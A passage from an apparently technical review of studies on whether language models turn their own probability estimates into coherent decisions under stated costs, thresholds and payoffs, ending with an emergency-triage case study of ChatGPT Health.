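To measure how far a model follows the instruction, an analyst fits the implied cost ratio again, this time to the decisions made with the costs in the prompt. The probabilities still come from the belief prompt. Comparing the new ratio with the requested one isn't enough, because a model whose default was already 8 would appear to obey a request for 8 even if it ignored it. In the May study, Yamin and colleagues therefore measure movement from the baseline. Their formula is equivalent to

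movement = log(new ratio / baseline ratio) / log(requested ratio / baseline ratio)

A value of 0 means that the ratio hasn't moved, and 1 means that it has reached the requested level. Values from 0.8 to 1.2 count as approximately on target. Lower positive values mean that the ratio undershot, higher values mean that it overshot, and negative values mean that it moved the wrong way.

Suppose a model's baseline ratio is 2 and the requested ratio is 8, two doublings away. The requested ratio gives a threshold of 0.11, so the model should refer a patient with a probability of 0.15 and keep one with a probability of 0.08 at home.

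| Result | New ratio | Movement | New threshold | Patient at 0.15 | Patient at 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undershoots | 4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | do not refer | do not refer |
| On target | 7.5 | 0.95 | 0.12 | refer | do not refer |
| Overshoots | 16 | 1.5 | 0.06 | refer | refer |
| Moves the wrong way | 1 | −0.5 | 0.50 | do not refer | do not refer |

Undershooting and moving the wrong way lead to the same two decisions here. They would differ for a patient at 0.25, whom the model refers at a ratio of 4 but not at a ratio of 1.

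The measure can mislead when the baseline is close to the request. If the baseline is 7, the request is 8 and the new estimate is 6.5, the movement is about −0.55, even though the threshold has changed only from 0.125 to 0.133, which could easily be estimation error.

The opposite problem arises when the baseline is almost zero, as it was for the cost of deferral in some settings. Suppose the estimated cost of a deferral relative to a false positive is 0.001 at baseline, the prompt specifies 0.4, and the new estimate is 0.15. The movement is 0.84, which counts as on target. But if a false negative costs 5 times as much as a false positive, the model will defer at probabilities from 0.03 to 0.85, when it should defer only from 0.08 to 0.60, so the thresholds are worth reporting alongside the movement.

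### How far the models moved

Yamin and colleagues gave the four models from their diagnosis study several sets of losses and refitted the costs after each. The fitted cost ratios usually moved in the right direction, but by very different amounts. GPT-5 High hit the target ratio most often and moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. GPT-5 Minimal undershot most often and moved the wrong way in 25.0%. Llama 4 Scout overshot most often, and DeepSeek-R1 moved the wrong way most often.

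The two GPT-5 results suggest that reasoning helps, since they come from the same model at different reasoning settings. Reasoning alone evidently isn't enough, because DeepSeek-R1 also reasons before it answers. Several newer models followed stated ratios much more closely in the triage study.

Wrong-way movement was more common for the ratio of false negatives to false positives than for the ratio of deferrals to false positives. This may be because models copied the sample answer in the prompts, which is a simpler explanation than that they understand the loss from deferral better. As in the supplied-probability prompts, the sample answer to whether the model can decide is "Yes" instead of "No", so a model that copied it would defer less whatever the losses were. Deferring less would count as movement in the right direction if the model's baseline deferral loss was close to zero.

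With the losses in the prompt, the refitted costs matched between 73.7% and 77.4% of each model's decisions, compared with 61.3% to 82.2% at baseline. This match rate measures consistency rather than compliance, so a model could score 100% while ignoring the instruction if it followed some cost ratio of its own. GPT-5 Minimal's match rate on diabetes was 99.5%, the highest of any model on any task with stated losses, which suggests that it still gave almost every patient the same answer.

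### Predicting the benefit of an instruction

If a model's decisions come from its probabilities and a set of costs, an analyst should be able to predict how much a utility prompt will help. Yamin and colleagues tested this with the kind of simulation they used for supplied probabilities, but they kept the elicited probabilities and replaced the baseline costs with the requested ones. They compared the predicted percentage fall in total loss, calculated using the requested costs, with the model's actual fall.

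Suppose twenty patients each have an elicited probability of 0.15, three of them are ill, and the stated ratio is 8. A decision-maker with a baseline ratio of 2 keeps all twenty at home, for a loss of 3 × 8 = 24. If it fully adopts the stated ratio, it refers all twenty, for a loss of 17. The predicted gain is 7/24, or 29%. But if the real model moves only to a ratio of 4, its threshold is 0.20, so it still keeps everyone at home and gains nothing.

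Predictions that assumed full adoption had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual gains and accounted for 31% of their variation. When Yamin and colleagues instead used the costs fitted to the model's decisions after the instruction, the correlation rose to 0.91 and the predictions accounted for 83% of the variation.

The gap between the two correlations suggests that the first prediction failed mainly because the models adopted costs other than the requested ones. After the instruction, their decisions still looked consistent with their original probabilities and a definite set of costs. If the instruction had made the decisions erratic, or had substantially changed the models' probabilities, replacing the requested costs with the adopted ones would probably have improved the prediction much less.

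As with supplied probabilities, some of the improvement is inevitable. The correlation of 0.56 is more persuasive because it uses nothing from the decisions made after the instruction. For supplied probabilities, the correlation was −0.26. Stated costs seem to act on a model's priorities more cleanly than a supplied probability acts on its beliefs. Still, almost any change would help most where the baseline decisions were worst, so a general reduction in deferral could produce part of the correlation. The correlation could also be high even if the predicted gains were the wrong size.

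If a model undershoots by a predictable amount, the user can compensate by exaggerating. For example, if a model always moves half of the logarithmic distance from a baseline of 2 to the requested value, a user who wants 8 can request 32. But the amount of movement varied so much between settings that an exaggeration tuned to one task might badly overshoot on another.

### Payoffs for the model's own success

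In the diagnosis tasks, the uncertain event is a fact about a patient. Other researchers have stated payoffs that depend on whether the model itself succeeds. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models contracts to write short computer programs. A model earned $1 if its program passed every test, lost $1 if it failed any, and received nothing if it declined. To maximise its expected profit, a model should accept a contract when its probability of success is above 0.50.

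Each model received nine contracts in a row and could see the results of earlier ones. Barkan and colleagues built the sequences from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They used each of the 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks once, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. (They adjusted the tasks slightly for two models released later.)

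All the models were overconfident. Even after nine contracts, their average predicted success rate was above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions, and its average profit stayed close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its predictions somewhat but became much more selective. By the fifth offer it was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose.

Barkan and colleagues tested whether the decisions followed from the probabilities by finding the threshold that best separated accepted from declined contracts at each level of accumulated profit. These thresholds classified nearly all decisions correctly. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decided approximately rationally but did poorly because their probabilities were inflated.

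Each model stated its probability immediately before its decision, in the same reply. A visible probability can make decisions look more consistent than they otherwise would, as with GPT-5 High in the May study, so the evidence for consistent choice is weaker than it looks. The contract study shows that models can act on a number they have just written, but not that the same number would explain a decision made in a fresh context.

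Wang and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they asked models difficult exam questions and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties, and their stated confidence hardly changed. The table gives results for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty. The last column gives the score each model would have received if a program had made it abstain whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold.

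| Model | Average confidence | Decisions consistent with confidence | Actual score | Score with the rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.76 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |

Abstaining on every question would score 0, so the last two columns show roughly how much of each model's loss came from its choices and how much from overconfidence. Enforcing the rule removes the losses from choices inconsistent with the stated confidence, and any loss that remains comes from that confidence being too high. Almost all of GPT-5-nano's loss came from its choices, while overconfidence caused more than half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's loss.

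Adding an instruction that told the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain barely changed their behaviour. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a deep-seated tendency to answer. That seems plausible, since people normally expect an answer to an exam question but don't assume that a contract offer will be accepted. The contract prompt also repeatedly encouraged models to decline.

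### Betting against a market

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) used bets on future events, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They first asked seven models for probabilities on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, without mentioning a bet. In a separate prompt, they gave each model $100, a market probability and a utility function to maximise.

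The market probability acts as the threshold. If Yes costs m per dollar of payout and the model's probability is p, buying Yes is profitable on average when p is above m, and buying No is profitable when p is below m. No can therefore be the better bet even when the event seems likely, for example when p is 0.80 and m is 0.90.

The utility function determines the size of the bet. With linear utility, where every dollar is worth the same, the model should bet the whole $100 on the favourable side. With logarithmic utility, where each extra dollar is worth less, it should follow the Kelly criterion and bet a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of the $100 on Yes, or (m − p)/m on No. At p = 0.35 and m = 0.25, it should bet 0.10/0.75 of the $100 on Yes, or about $13.33.

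A trial run with a fair coin showed that most of the models could do the task. GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models bet exactly the right amount every time, and only Gemma 2 9B ever chose the wrong side. They did this even though one of the examples in the prompt was wrong. For a probability of 0.15 and a price of 0.25, the example gives a bet of $13.3 on No, but the formula gives $40.

On the real questions, no model bet on the side implied by its elicited probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models chose the wrong side in most cases. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet than placing no bet. Better-calibrated models weren't reliably more consistent.

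Inaccurate forecasts can't explain these results, because Pal and colleagues judged each bet by the model's own probability. But the model may have used a different probability when it bet. The betting prompt includes the market price, which the belief prompt did not, and an instruction to form an estimate again. The model might reasonably move its estimate towards the market price, which would justify a smaller bet but not a change of side. If its original estimate was 0.30 and the price was 0.45, any average of the two would still be below 0.45.

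When a model's estimate is close to the price, random variation could move it to the other side. Suppose the typical estimate is 0.05 above the price and each answer varies with a standard deviation of 0.10, as in the diagnosis tasks. Two independent answers would then fall on the same side of the price only 57% of the time, compared with 96% if the typical estimate were 0.20 away. However, independent variation around a single estimate can't reduce agreement below 50%, so it doesn't explain the GPT models' lower rates. The bets were also stable, since the sides each model chose under the two utility functions had a correlation of about 0.90.

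The betting prompt seems to have shifted the decisions systematically, possibly because of its worked example. In the printed prompt for the revenue question, the example assumes a probability 0.10 above the market price and recommends a bet on Yes. A model that followed it would bet on Yes even when its earlier probability favoured No. Pal and colleagues could test this by reversing the example and recording the model's estimate before it bets. If that estimate supports the bet, it is inconsistent with the earlier probability; otherwise, the model failed to act on the estimate it had just formed.

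### Risk aversion or incoherence

If a model puts its chance of success at 0.60 and declines a contract that earns $1 for success and loses $1 for failure, it gives up an average profit of $0.20. The refusal can still be coherent, because a risk-averse person may refuse a favourable bet if losing a dollar would hurt more than winning one would help.

Barkan and colleagues estimate this aversion from the acceptance thresholds. If u(w) is the utility of having accumulated profit w, a model at its threshold t is indifferent between accepting and declining:

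t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 makes it possible to calculate the rest of the curve. For example, if the threshold at w = 0 is 0.70, then u(−1) is −0.70/0.30, or −2.33, so a loss of $1 weighs 2.33 times as much as a gain of $1. The paper found risk aversion in every model at every level of profit. Every curve also rose with profit, which the paper treats as a requirement of rationality.

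That second requirement adds almost nothing to the first. Rearranging the equation gives

u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − t)/t] × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

If the threshold is between 0 and 1, the multiplier is positive, so each extra dollar must have positive utility if the first one does. The utility curve would therefore rise even if the thresholds at different levels of profit were inconsistent with each other. The evidence for rational choice depends instead on how well a threshold separates the accepted contracts from the declined ones.

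Taken literally, strong risk aversion over single dollars also has absurd consequences. If the threshold is 0.70 at every level of profit, each dollar is worth only 43% as much as the one before. The total utility of all possible winnings is then 1.75, while losing $1 has a utility of −2.33. An agent with these utilities would refuse a coin toss between losing $1 and winning any sum.

A more likely reason for high thresholds is the wording of the contract prompt. It sets maximum profit as the goal, but also tells the model to decline any contract on which it isn't confident and to be more careful after failures. A model that declines at 0.60 may be following those instructions. It may also be correcting for overconfidence, having learned that its probabilities are too high. If it succeeds on only half of the tasks to which it gives 0.70, a threshold of 0.70 maximises profit, and the analyst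 has mistaken this correction for a dislike of risk.

Risk aversion explains even less in the other two studies. It can justify a smaller bet on the favourable side of a market, but not a bet on the unfavourable side, which adds risk and loses money on average. Answering an exam question at 67% confidence when a mistake loses 10 points is the opposite of risk-averse. A model is also incoherent, whatever its attitude to risk, if it regularly accepts contracts at 0.55 and declines otherwise identical ones at 0.60.

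Careful wording of the payoffs can remove the ambiguity. An instruction to minimise expected cost rules out risk aversion, because it specifies how to weigh a chance of a loss. When the payoffs are in money, an experimenter can replace each dollar with a ticket in a 100-ticket lottery for one prize. A contract with a 0.60 chance of gaining a ticket and a 0.40 chance of losing one then raises the chance of winning the prize by 0.2 percentage points. Anyone who wants the prize and maximises expected utility should accept the contract, however risk-averse they are about money.

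## Stating the probability at which to act

A threshold prompt states the threshold, so the model only has to compare its own probability with that number and no longer has to derive the threshold from the costs.

### A matched pair of prompts

In the threshold prompt for the triage study, Yamin and colleagues tell the model to judge the probability that the patient needs emergency care now, then answer yes if that probability is at least the stated number and no if it is lower. The prompt doesn't mention the harm from a wrong yes or a wrong no.

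Suppose a clinic considers a missed emergency four times as bad as an unnecessary visit. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. The table compares the two prompts for the man with red urine, assuming the model estimates his probability of an emergency at 0.30.

| | Utility prompt | Threshold prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What it states | A missed emergency costs 4 and an unnecessary visit costs 1; choose the lower expected cost | Judge the probability first; answer yes if it is at least 0.20 |
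| What the model must work out | Referring costs 0.70 × 1 = 0.70; not referring costs 0.30 × 4 = 1.20 | 0.30 is above 0.20 |
| Correct answer | Yes | Yes |

The two prompts can differ when the model's probability is exactly 0.20, since either answer then satisfies the utility prompt but the threshold prompt requires a yes. Models tend to give round numbers, so such ties could be common. An analyst can exclude the ties or choose a cost ratio that gives a less round threshold.

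If the model can also defer, the prompt needs two thresholds, such as 0.08 and 0.60 for the diagnosis losses of 1, 5 and 0.4 used earlier.

### Locating a fault

The matched pair can help an analyst find out why a model decides badly. In the table below, a model "follows" the costs or the threshold if its decisions switch at about the right elicited probability for each of several stated values.

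| Pattern | Likely fault | What could upset the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the threshold but not the costs | The model doesn't convert the costs into a threshold correctly | The threshold prompt also tells the model to judge the probability first, which may be what helped; or the costs changed its estimate |
| Follows neither | The model doesn't apply the probability it reported, or its estimate changed between queries | The model might follow the same instruction in different words |
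| Follows both, but outcomes are poor | The probabilities are wrong | The cases may be so uncertain that even accurate probabilities lead to many errors |
| Follows the costs but not the threshold | Unclear, since the threshold prompt should be easier | The model may become more cautious whenever a prompt mentions harm, without calculating anything |

These diagnoses come from reasoning about the design of the prompts rather than from experiments, but an analyst can test most of the doubts. Adding "judge the probability first" to the utility prompt would make the pair more alike. Stating a cost ratio below 1 should lead a model to refer fewer patients, which would not happen if the model reacts only to the mention of harm. If outcomes are poor, correcting the probabilities with labelled cases should reduce the losses, unless the cases are hard. Using several wordings of each prompt, with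 a threshold fitted to each wording, would guard against a fault in one of them.

### Why more abstentions do not show that a model follows a threshold

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested thresholds on factual questions, where the model acts by answering and holds back by abstaining. The scoring rule, from Adam Kalai and colleagues, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and t points for an abstention. An answer with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, so the model should answer when p is above t. The threshold equals the reward for abstaining, so no conversion is needed. At t = 0.75, the prompt tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%, and adds that an abstention counts as 75% correct.

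The main tests used four small open models: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Their developers have published both the models and their stages of training. The models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Moon tested three successive training stages of each, 12 versions in all, and added eight other models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Some prompts also had a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the percentage of 500 questions on which each model abstained.

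| Model | No rule | t = 0.50 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.90 | No rule, with reply line | t = 0.50, with line | t = 0.75, with line | t = 0.90, with line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Mean of the 12 versions | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
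| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the reply line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. When the threshold rose from 0.50 to 0.90, average abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold's value did. Two paraphrases of the 0.75 rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, while a prompt that permitted "I don't know" but gave no threshold produced 55%.

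Abstention rises from 4% with the plain question to over 90% with the full prompt, but that comparison alone does not show that the threshold caused the rise. Even a steady rise with the threshold would not show that the model was declining the right questions. Suppose a model has a 0.95 chance of being right on 40 questions, 0.80 on another 30 and 0.40 on a further 30. It should decline 30 questions at a threshold of 0.50 and 60 at a threshold of 0.90. A model that declined 30 and then 60 questions at random would have the same abstention rates. At 0.90, however, the model that followed the rule would score 2 points more than one that abstained on everything, while the random one would score 6.4 points less on average.

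The random model would also answer some questions at 0.90 that it had declined at 0.50. A model that applied the rule to fixed probabilities would never do so. Without the reply line, Moon found such reversals on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40.1% for the released version of OLMo 3. These reversals don't prove that the model ignored the rule, because stating a threshold might change its estimates. The count also depends on how abstentions are identified. For the main results, Moon used another language model to classify the replies. When a program instead searched the first sentence for phrases such as "not sure", reversals remained common in OLMo 3 but fell to at most 2.3% of questions in the other models.

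With the reply line there were few reversals, because the models declined nearly everything at every threshold. Declining this often would be correct if they rated almost all their answers as more likely wrong than right, but their own assessments contained enough information to do better. In a new conversation, Moon asked each model whether its answer was true, and used labelled questions to convert how strongly it answered "true" into a calibrated probability. A program that answered only when this probability exceeded the threshold answered 46% of questions at 0.50, with 71% of those answers correct, and 4% of questions at 0.90. The conversion did not always transfer between sets of questions. When Moon fitted it on one set and used it on another at a threshold of 0.75, the program scored worse than it would have by abstaining on everything.

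An abstention rate of 93% leaves little room for a rise, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a model that abstained much less often. The researchers told Qwen3-14B to answer only if its probability of being correct was above a stated number, and otherwise to reply "IDK". On the same 200 questions, it answered 78% at a threshold of 0.60 and 75% at 0.95. The share of wrong answers, judged by strict matching with a reference list, hardly changed, from 44% to 43%. A program that applied the threshold to the same model's calibrated self-assessments answered 46.5% of the questions at 0.60 and none at 0.90.

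### When the prompt supplies the probability

To test whether models can compare a probability with a threshold, Moon put the probability in the prompt, as in the earlier diagnosis experiments. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, and a statement that this answer had, for example, a 70% probability of being correct. The model then had to give the answer or abstain under the same scoring rule.

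Moon used seven probabilities. At 60%, 70%, 80% and 85%, a model should give the answer when the threshold is 0.50 and abstain when it is 0.90. At 20%, 40% and 95%, the change of threshold should make no difference. If D is the probability of giving the answer at a threshold of 0.50 minus the probability of giving it at 0.90, the measure of response is

average D at 60, 70, 80 and 85% − average D at 20, 40 and 95%

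A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on 50 questions, a very small effect but distinguishable from zero. Moon also tried an abstract prompt that mentioned a quiz question and a candidate answer without showing either, and the average rose to 0.182. The Tulu 3 versions improved most, from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51.

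A model whose decisions change gradually around the correct threshold could score only 0.22, so a low score doesn't always mean that the threshold is in the wrong place. Moon therefore also estimated the supplied probability at which each model was equally likely to answer and to abstain. For the released version of OLMo 3, this point was 0.55, 0.64 and 0.68 at stated thresholds of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90. It rose with the stated threshold, but only about a third as much. For Tulu 3 it fell slightly as the stated threshold rose.

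Moon adds several qualifications. The decisions of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 depended about as much on the model's own assessment of the answer as on the supplied number, so the test doesn't isolate how they compare a probability with the threshold. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the supplied number, so a failure to apply the threshold is more plausible in its case, though the test can't rule out other causes. The abstract version used only one prompt for each combination of probability and threshold. Success with a supplied probability didn't guarantee success without one. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on the test, but raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 increased its abstention on real questions by only 3.4 points, even with the reply line.

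### Solving, confidence and expected value

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar gap between abstract and real questions when the prompt stated payoffs instead of a threshold. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a reward for a correct answer, a penalty for a wrong one and 0 for refusing. They distinguish three skills: solving the question, estimating confidence in the solution, and using that confidence to compare the expected values of answering and refusing.

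The models rarely calculated expected values unprompted. When a wrong answer lost a point and a correct one earned nothing, answering could never raise the score, yet three leading models of 2024 refused only 6% to 42% of difficult science questions. Wu and colleagues read 100 of the models' explanations and found expected-value calculations in only four, all of them correct. They then replaced the question with a gamble on which of four boxes held a prize. The models calculated expected values in 95 of 100 sampled replies and refused 93% to 99% of the gambles that could only lose points. The improvement doesn't come from the calculation alone, because confidence is also easy to estimate when each box has a one-in-four chance.

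Wu and colleagues next split the task into three prompts. The first asked for a solution, the second showed the solution and asked for a confidence, and the third showed the solution, the confidence and the payoffs and asked whether to answer. The table gives average scores for six models. A score of 1 means every answer was correct, and refusing everything scores 0. With a reward of 1, a penalty of 8 makes the threshold 0.89, and a penalty of 4 makes it 0.80.

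| Questions | Penalty | Payoffs in one prompt | Three steps in one prompt | Three separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 8 | −0.36 | −0.39 | 0.01 |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 8 | −0.57 | −0.60 | −0.16 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 8 | −3.47 | −3.43 | −1.31 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 4 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 4 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 4 | −1.52 | −1.67 | −0.94 |

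Separate prompts helped in every row, while listing the same steps in one prompt mostly did not. Some of the gain could come from the models refusing more often in general, because random refusals move a negative score towards 0. Consistent with this, separate prompts did slightly worse than a single prompt when the penalty was so low that the models should always have answered. But random refusals would lower a positive score, so they can't explain the rise from 0.23 to 0.32. Wu and colleagues report that separate prompts improved most of the individual skills, including answer accuracy, so better decisions explain only part of the gain.

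Two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also did better with the separation. On the science questions with a penalty of 8, o3-mini's score rose from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23, but both would have scored higher by refusing every question.

### Larger and newer models

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found a much clearer response to stated thresholds in GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B. They used 1,000 factual questions with four options and told each model to answer only if it was more than T% confident, varying T from 0 to 100. They took each model's confidence C from the probability it had assigned to its chosen option in a separate prompt, after calibration. Leaving aside a small adjustment for difficulty, the threshold at which a model abstains half the time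 is

T* = a + b × C

A model that applied its confidence exactly as instructed would have a = 0 and b = 1. DeepSeek's b was 1.05, but the others ranged from 0.66 for Gemma to 1.80 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's a was −97.6, so a stated threshold of about 46% was enough to make it abstain half the time when its confidence was 80%. By the same formula, stated thresholds of 20% and 80% worked like thresholds of about 65% and 99%. At a threshold of 10%, as Moon notes, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions, although even a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right.

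With the original prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers used the one with the highest rate. Choosing a prompt this way favours a strong response, but the results also show that a model that barely responds to the threshold in one wording may still follow it in another. Moon varied the threshold in only one wording, with and without the reply line, so the small models might also do better with a different one.

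Frontier models of 2026 do better still in triage, where those that reason before answering generally act close to the stated threshold. Size probably explains some of the difference. In Moon's test with supplied probabilities, OLMo 2 scored 0.01 with 7 billion parameters and 0.25 with 32 billion. Reasoning doesn't seem to be enough in a small model. A version of OLMo 3 trained to reason abstained on 35% of 100 questions at a threshold of 0.75 and on 38% at 0.90, a difference that could easily be chance.

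The tasks also differ, because a triage prompt contains the evidence about the patient, whereas a factual question requires the model to judge its own memory. Moon cites results from Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models from 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) did abstain more on factual questions as the threshold rose. Yet at both 0.75 and 0.90, all four scored worse than they would have by abstaining on every question. A model that applied either threshold to well-calibrated probabilities would on average score at least as well as one that always abstained. These models must therefore have overestimated their chances of being right, or raised their own thresholds by too little. Giving them Moon's test with supplied probabilities would help to show which.

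## The four prompts applied to emergency triage

The man with red urine is one of a set of invented patients that other researchers had used to test ChatGPT Health, a health advice service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In more than half of the emergency cases in that test, the service failed to send the patient to an emergency department. In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues used the four prompts to ask language models about the same patients, to find out how much of the failure came from misjudging the patients and how much from giving too little weight to missed emergencies.

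### The test of ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gives only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other adds findings such as laboratory results. They made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and sex, whether the case included a misleading remark (such as a friend saying it was nothing serious), and whether it included an obstacle to care (such as poor insurance). For each of the 960 cases, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four recommendations: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

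Three physicians decided which answers were correct. They gave half of the vignettes a single triage level and the other half a range of two neighbouring levels. Only four vignettes had the emergency department as their single correct answer, and they cover two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The headline result is based on the 64 variants of these four vignettes. In 33 of them, the service told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

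| Vignette | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma, with findings | 13 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

The service missed none of the 128 variants of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis. But it wrongly recommended a doctor's visit in 83 of 128 cases that needed only monitoring at home. It sent none of those 128 cases to the emergency department.

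The service's explanations don't show whether its estimates or its priorities were at fault. In the asthma case, it identified an early sign of failing breathing but replied that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure". Requiring proof suggests a high decision threshold, but a model with a low estimate of the risk could produce the same sentence. With ketoacidosis, it sometimes called the condition mild and recommended treatment outside hospital. Ramaswamy and colleagues think it confused ketoacidosis with high blood sugar, which would be a medical mistake.

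OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower objected to the test's design, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that health conversations in ChatGPT don't typically unfold this way and calling the study "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued that their test was, if anything, too easy, because real users often leave out symptoms.

### The prompts for one patient

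All four of Yamin and colleagues' prompts begin with the same message from the patient, a man with red urine. He asks what his symptoms might mean and whether they are urgent, tells the model to use only the information he provides, and gives his age, symptoms and smoking history. The belief prompt then asks for the probability that he "genuinely" needs to be admitted to the emergency room now, meaning that he needs emergency-level care. The baseline-decision prompt asks whether he should be admitted now, and defines "yes" as going to the emergency department immediately.

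The word "admitted" could lead to a wrong estimate of the model's cost ratio, because it often means staying in hospital. A model might put the chance that a patient needs a hospital bed at 0.05 and the chance that he needs an emergency department at 0.20. If it reports 0.05 but refers the patient because of the 0.20, an analyst will conclude that its cost ratio is at least 19, when the decision shows only that the ratio is at least 4.

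The utility prompt adds the two costs, and the threshold prompt adds the cut-off. Both also include a reminder that the model has training in decision analysis. The reminder might change the model's decisions even without the costs, so a comparison with the baseline doesn't isolate the effect of the costs. But the reminder is the same at every cost ratio, so it can't explain why a model's decisions change from one ratio to another.

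Yamin and colleagues describe their instructions as ordinary language that a clinic might use, such as saying that a missed emergency is a certain number of times as serious as an unnecessary visit. But their utility prompt for this patient looks more like a formula, with "cost = 10" beside one error and "cost = 1" beside the other. The model might respond differently if a clinic gave it the same guidance in a sentence.

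The baseline-decision prompt asks for a decision with no stated priorities, and the utility prompts ask for one under each of seven cost ratios. Five of these ratios also have a matching threshold prompt. The table shows which decisions would be coherent if a model put the man's probability of an emergency at 0.12.

| Missed emergency : unnecessary visit | Threshold | Matching threshold prompt | Coherent decision at 0.12 |
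|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 100 | 0.99 | no | do not refer |
| 1 : 10 | 0.91 | yes | do not refer |
| 1 : 5 | 0.83 | yes | do not refer |
| 1 : 1 | 0.50 | yes | do not refer |
| 5 : 1 | 0.17 | yes | do not refer |
| 10 : 1 | 0.09 | yes | refer |
| 100 : 1 | 0.01 | no | refer |

When the prompt states no priorities, either answer could be coherent. Referring him implies that the model's default cost ratio is at least 7.3, and not referring him implies a lower ratio. Yamin and colleagues estimated one ratio for each model and instruction by fitting a logistic regression to the decisions about all the patients.

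The triage experiment included six models, each tested at three reasoning levels: GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and V4 Pro and V4 Flash from DeepSeek. GPT-5-mini was the most relevant because ChatGPT Health ran on a version of it at the time of the original test.

### Which patients count as emergencies

The original test had four possible answers, but the new prompts allow only two. For their main analysis, Yamin and colleagues count a case as an emergency only if the physicians considered the emergency department the only correct answer. They leave out cases in which the physicians accepted either the emergency department or seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

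A second analysis puts those borderline cases back, counts them as emergencies, and adds 288 supplementary cases from the original study. These include the 128 textbook emergencies. The other 160 appear to be variants of five scenarios about suicidal thoughts, since the numbers match.

| | Main set | Expanded set |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 576 | 1,248 |
| Vignettes behind them | 36 | 78 |
| Emergencies | 64 | 640 |
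| Non-emergencies | 512 | 608 |
| Borderline cases | left out | 448, counted as emergencies |

In the expanded set, 70% of the cases counted as emergencies are patients whom a physician might reasonably have sent to a doctor the next day. Keeping such a patient out of the emergency department is acceptable, but the analysis counts it as a miss. The main set avoids this problem but depends on only four emergency vignettes.

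Since implied cost ratios don't depend on the correct answers, Yamin and colleagues estimated them from all 1,248 cases.

### Decisions without stated priorities

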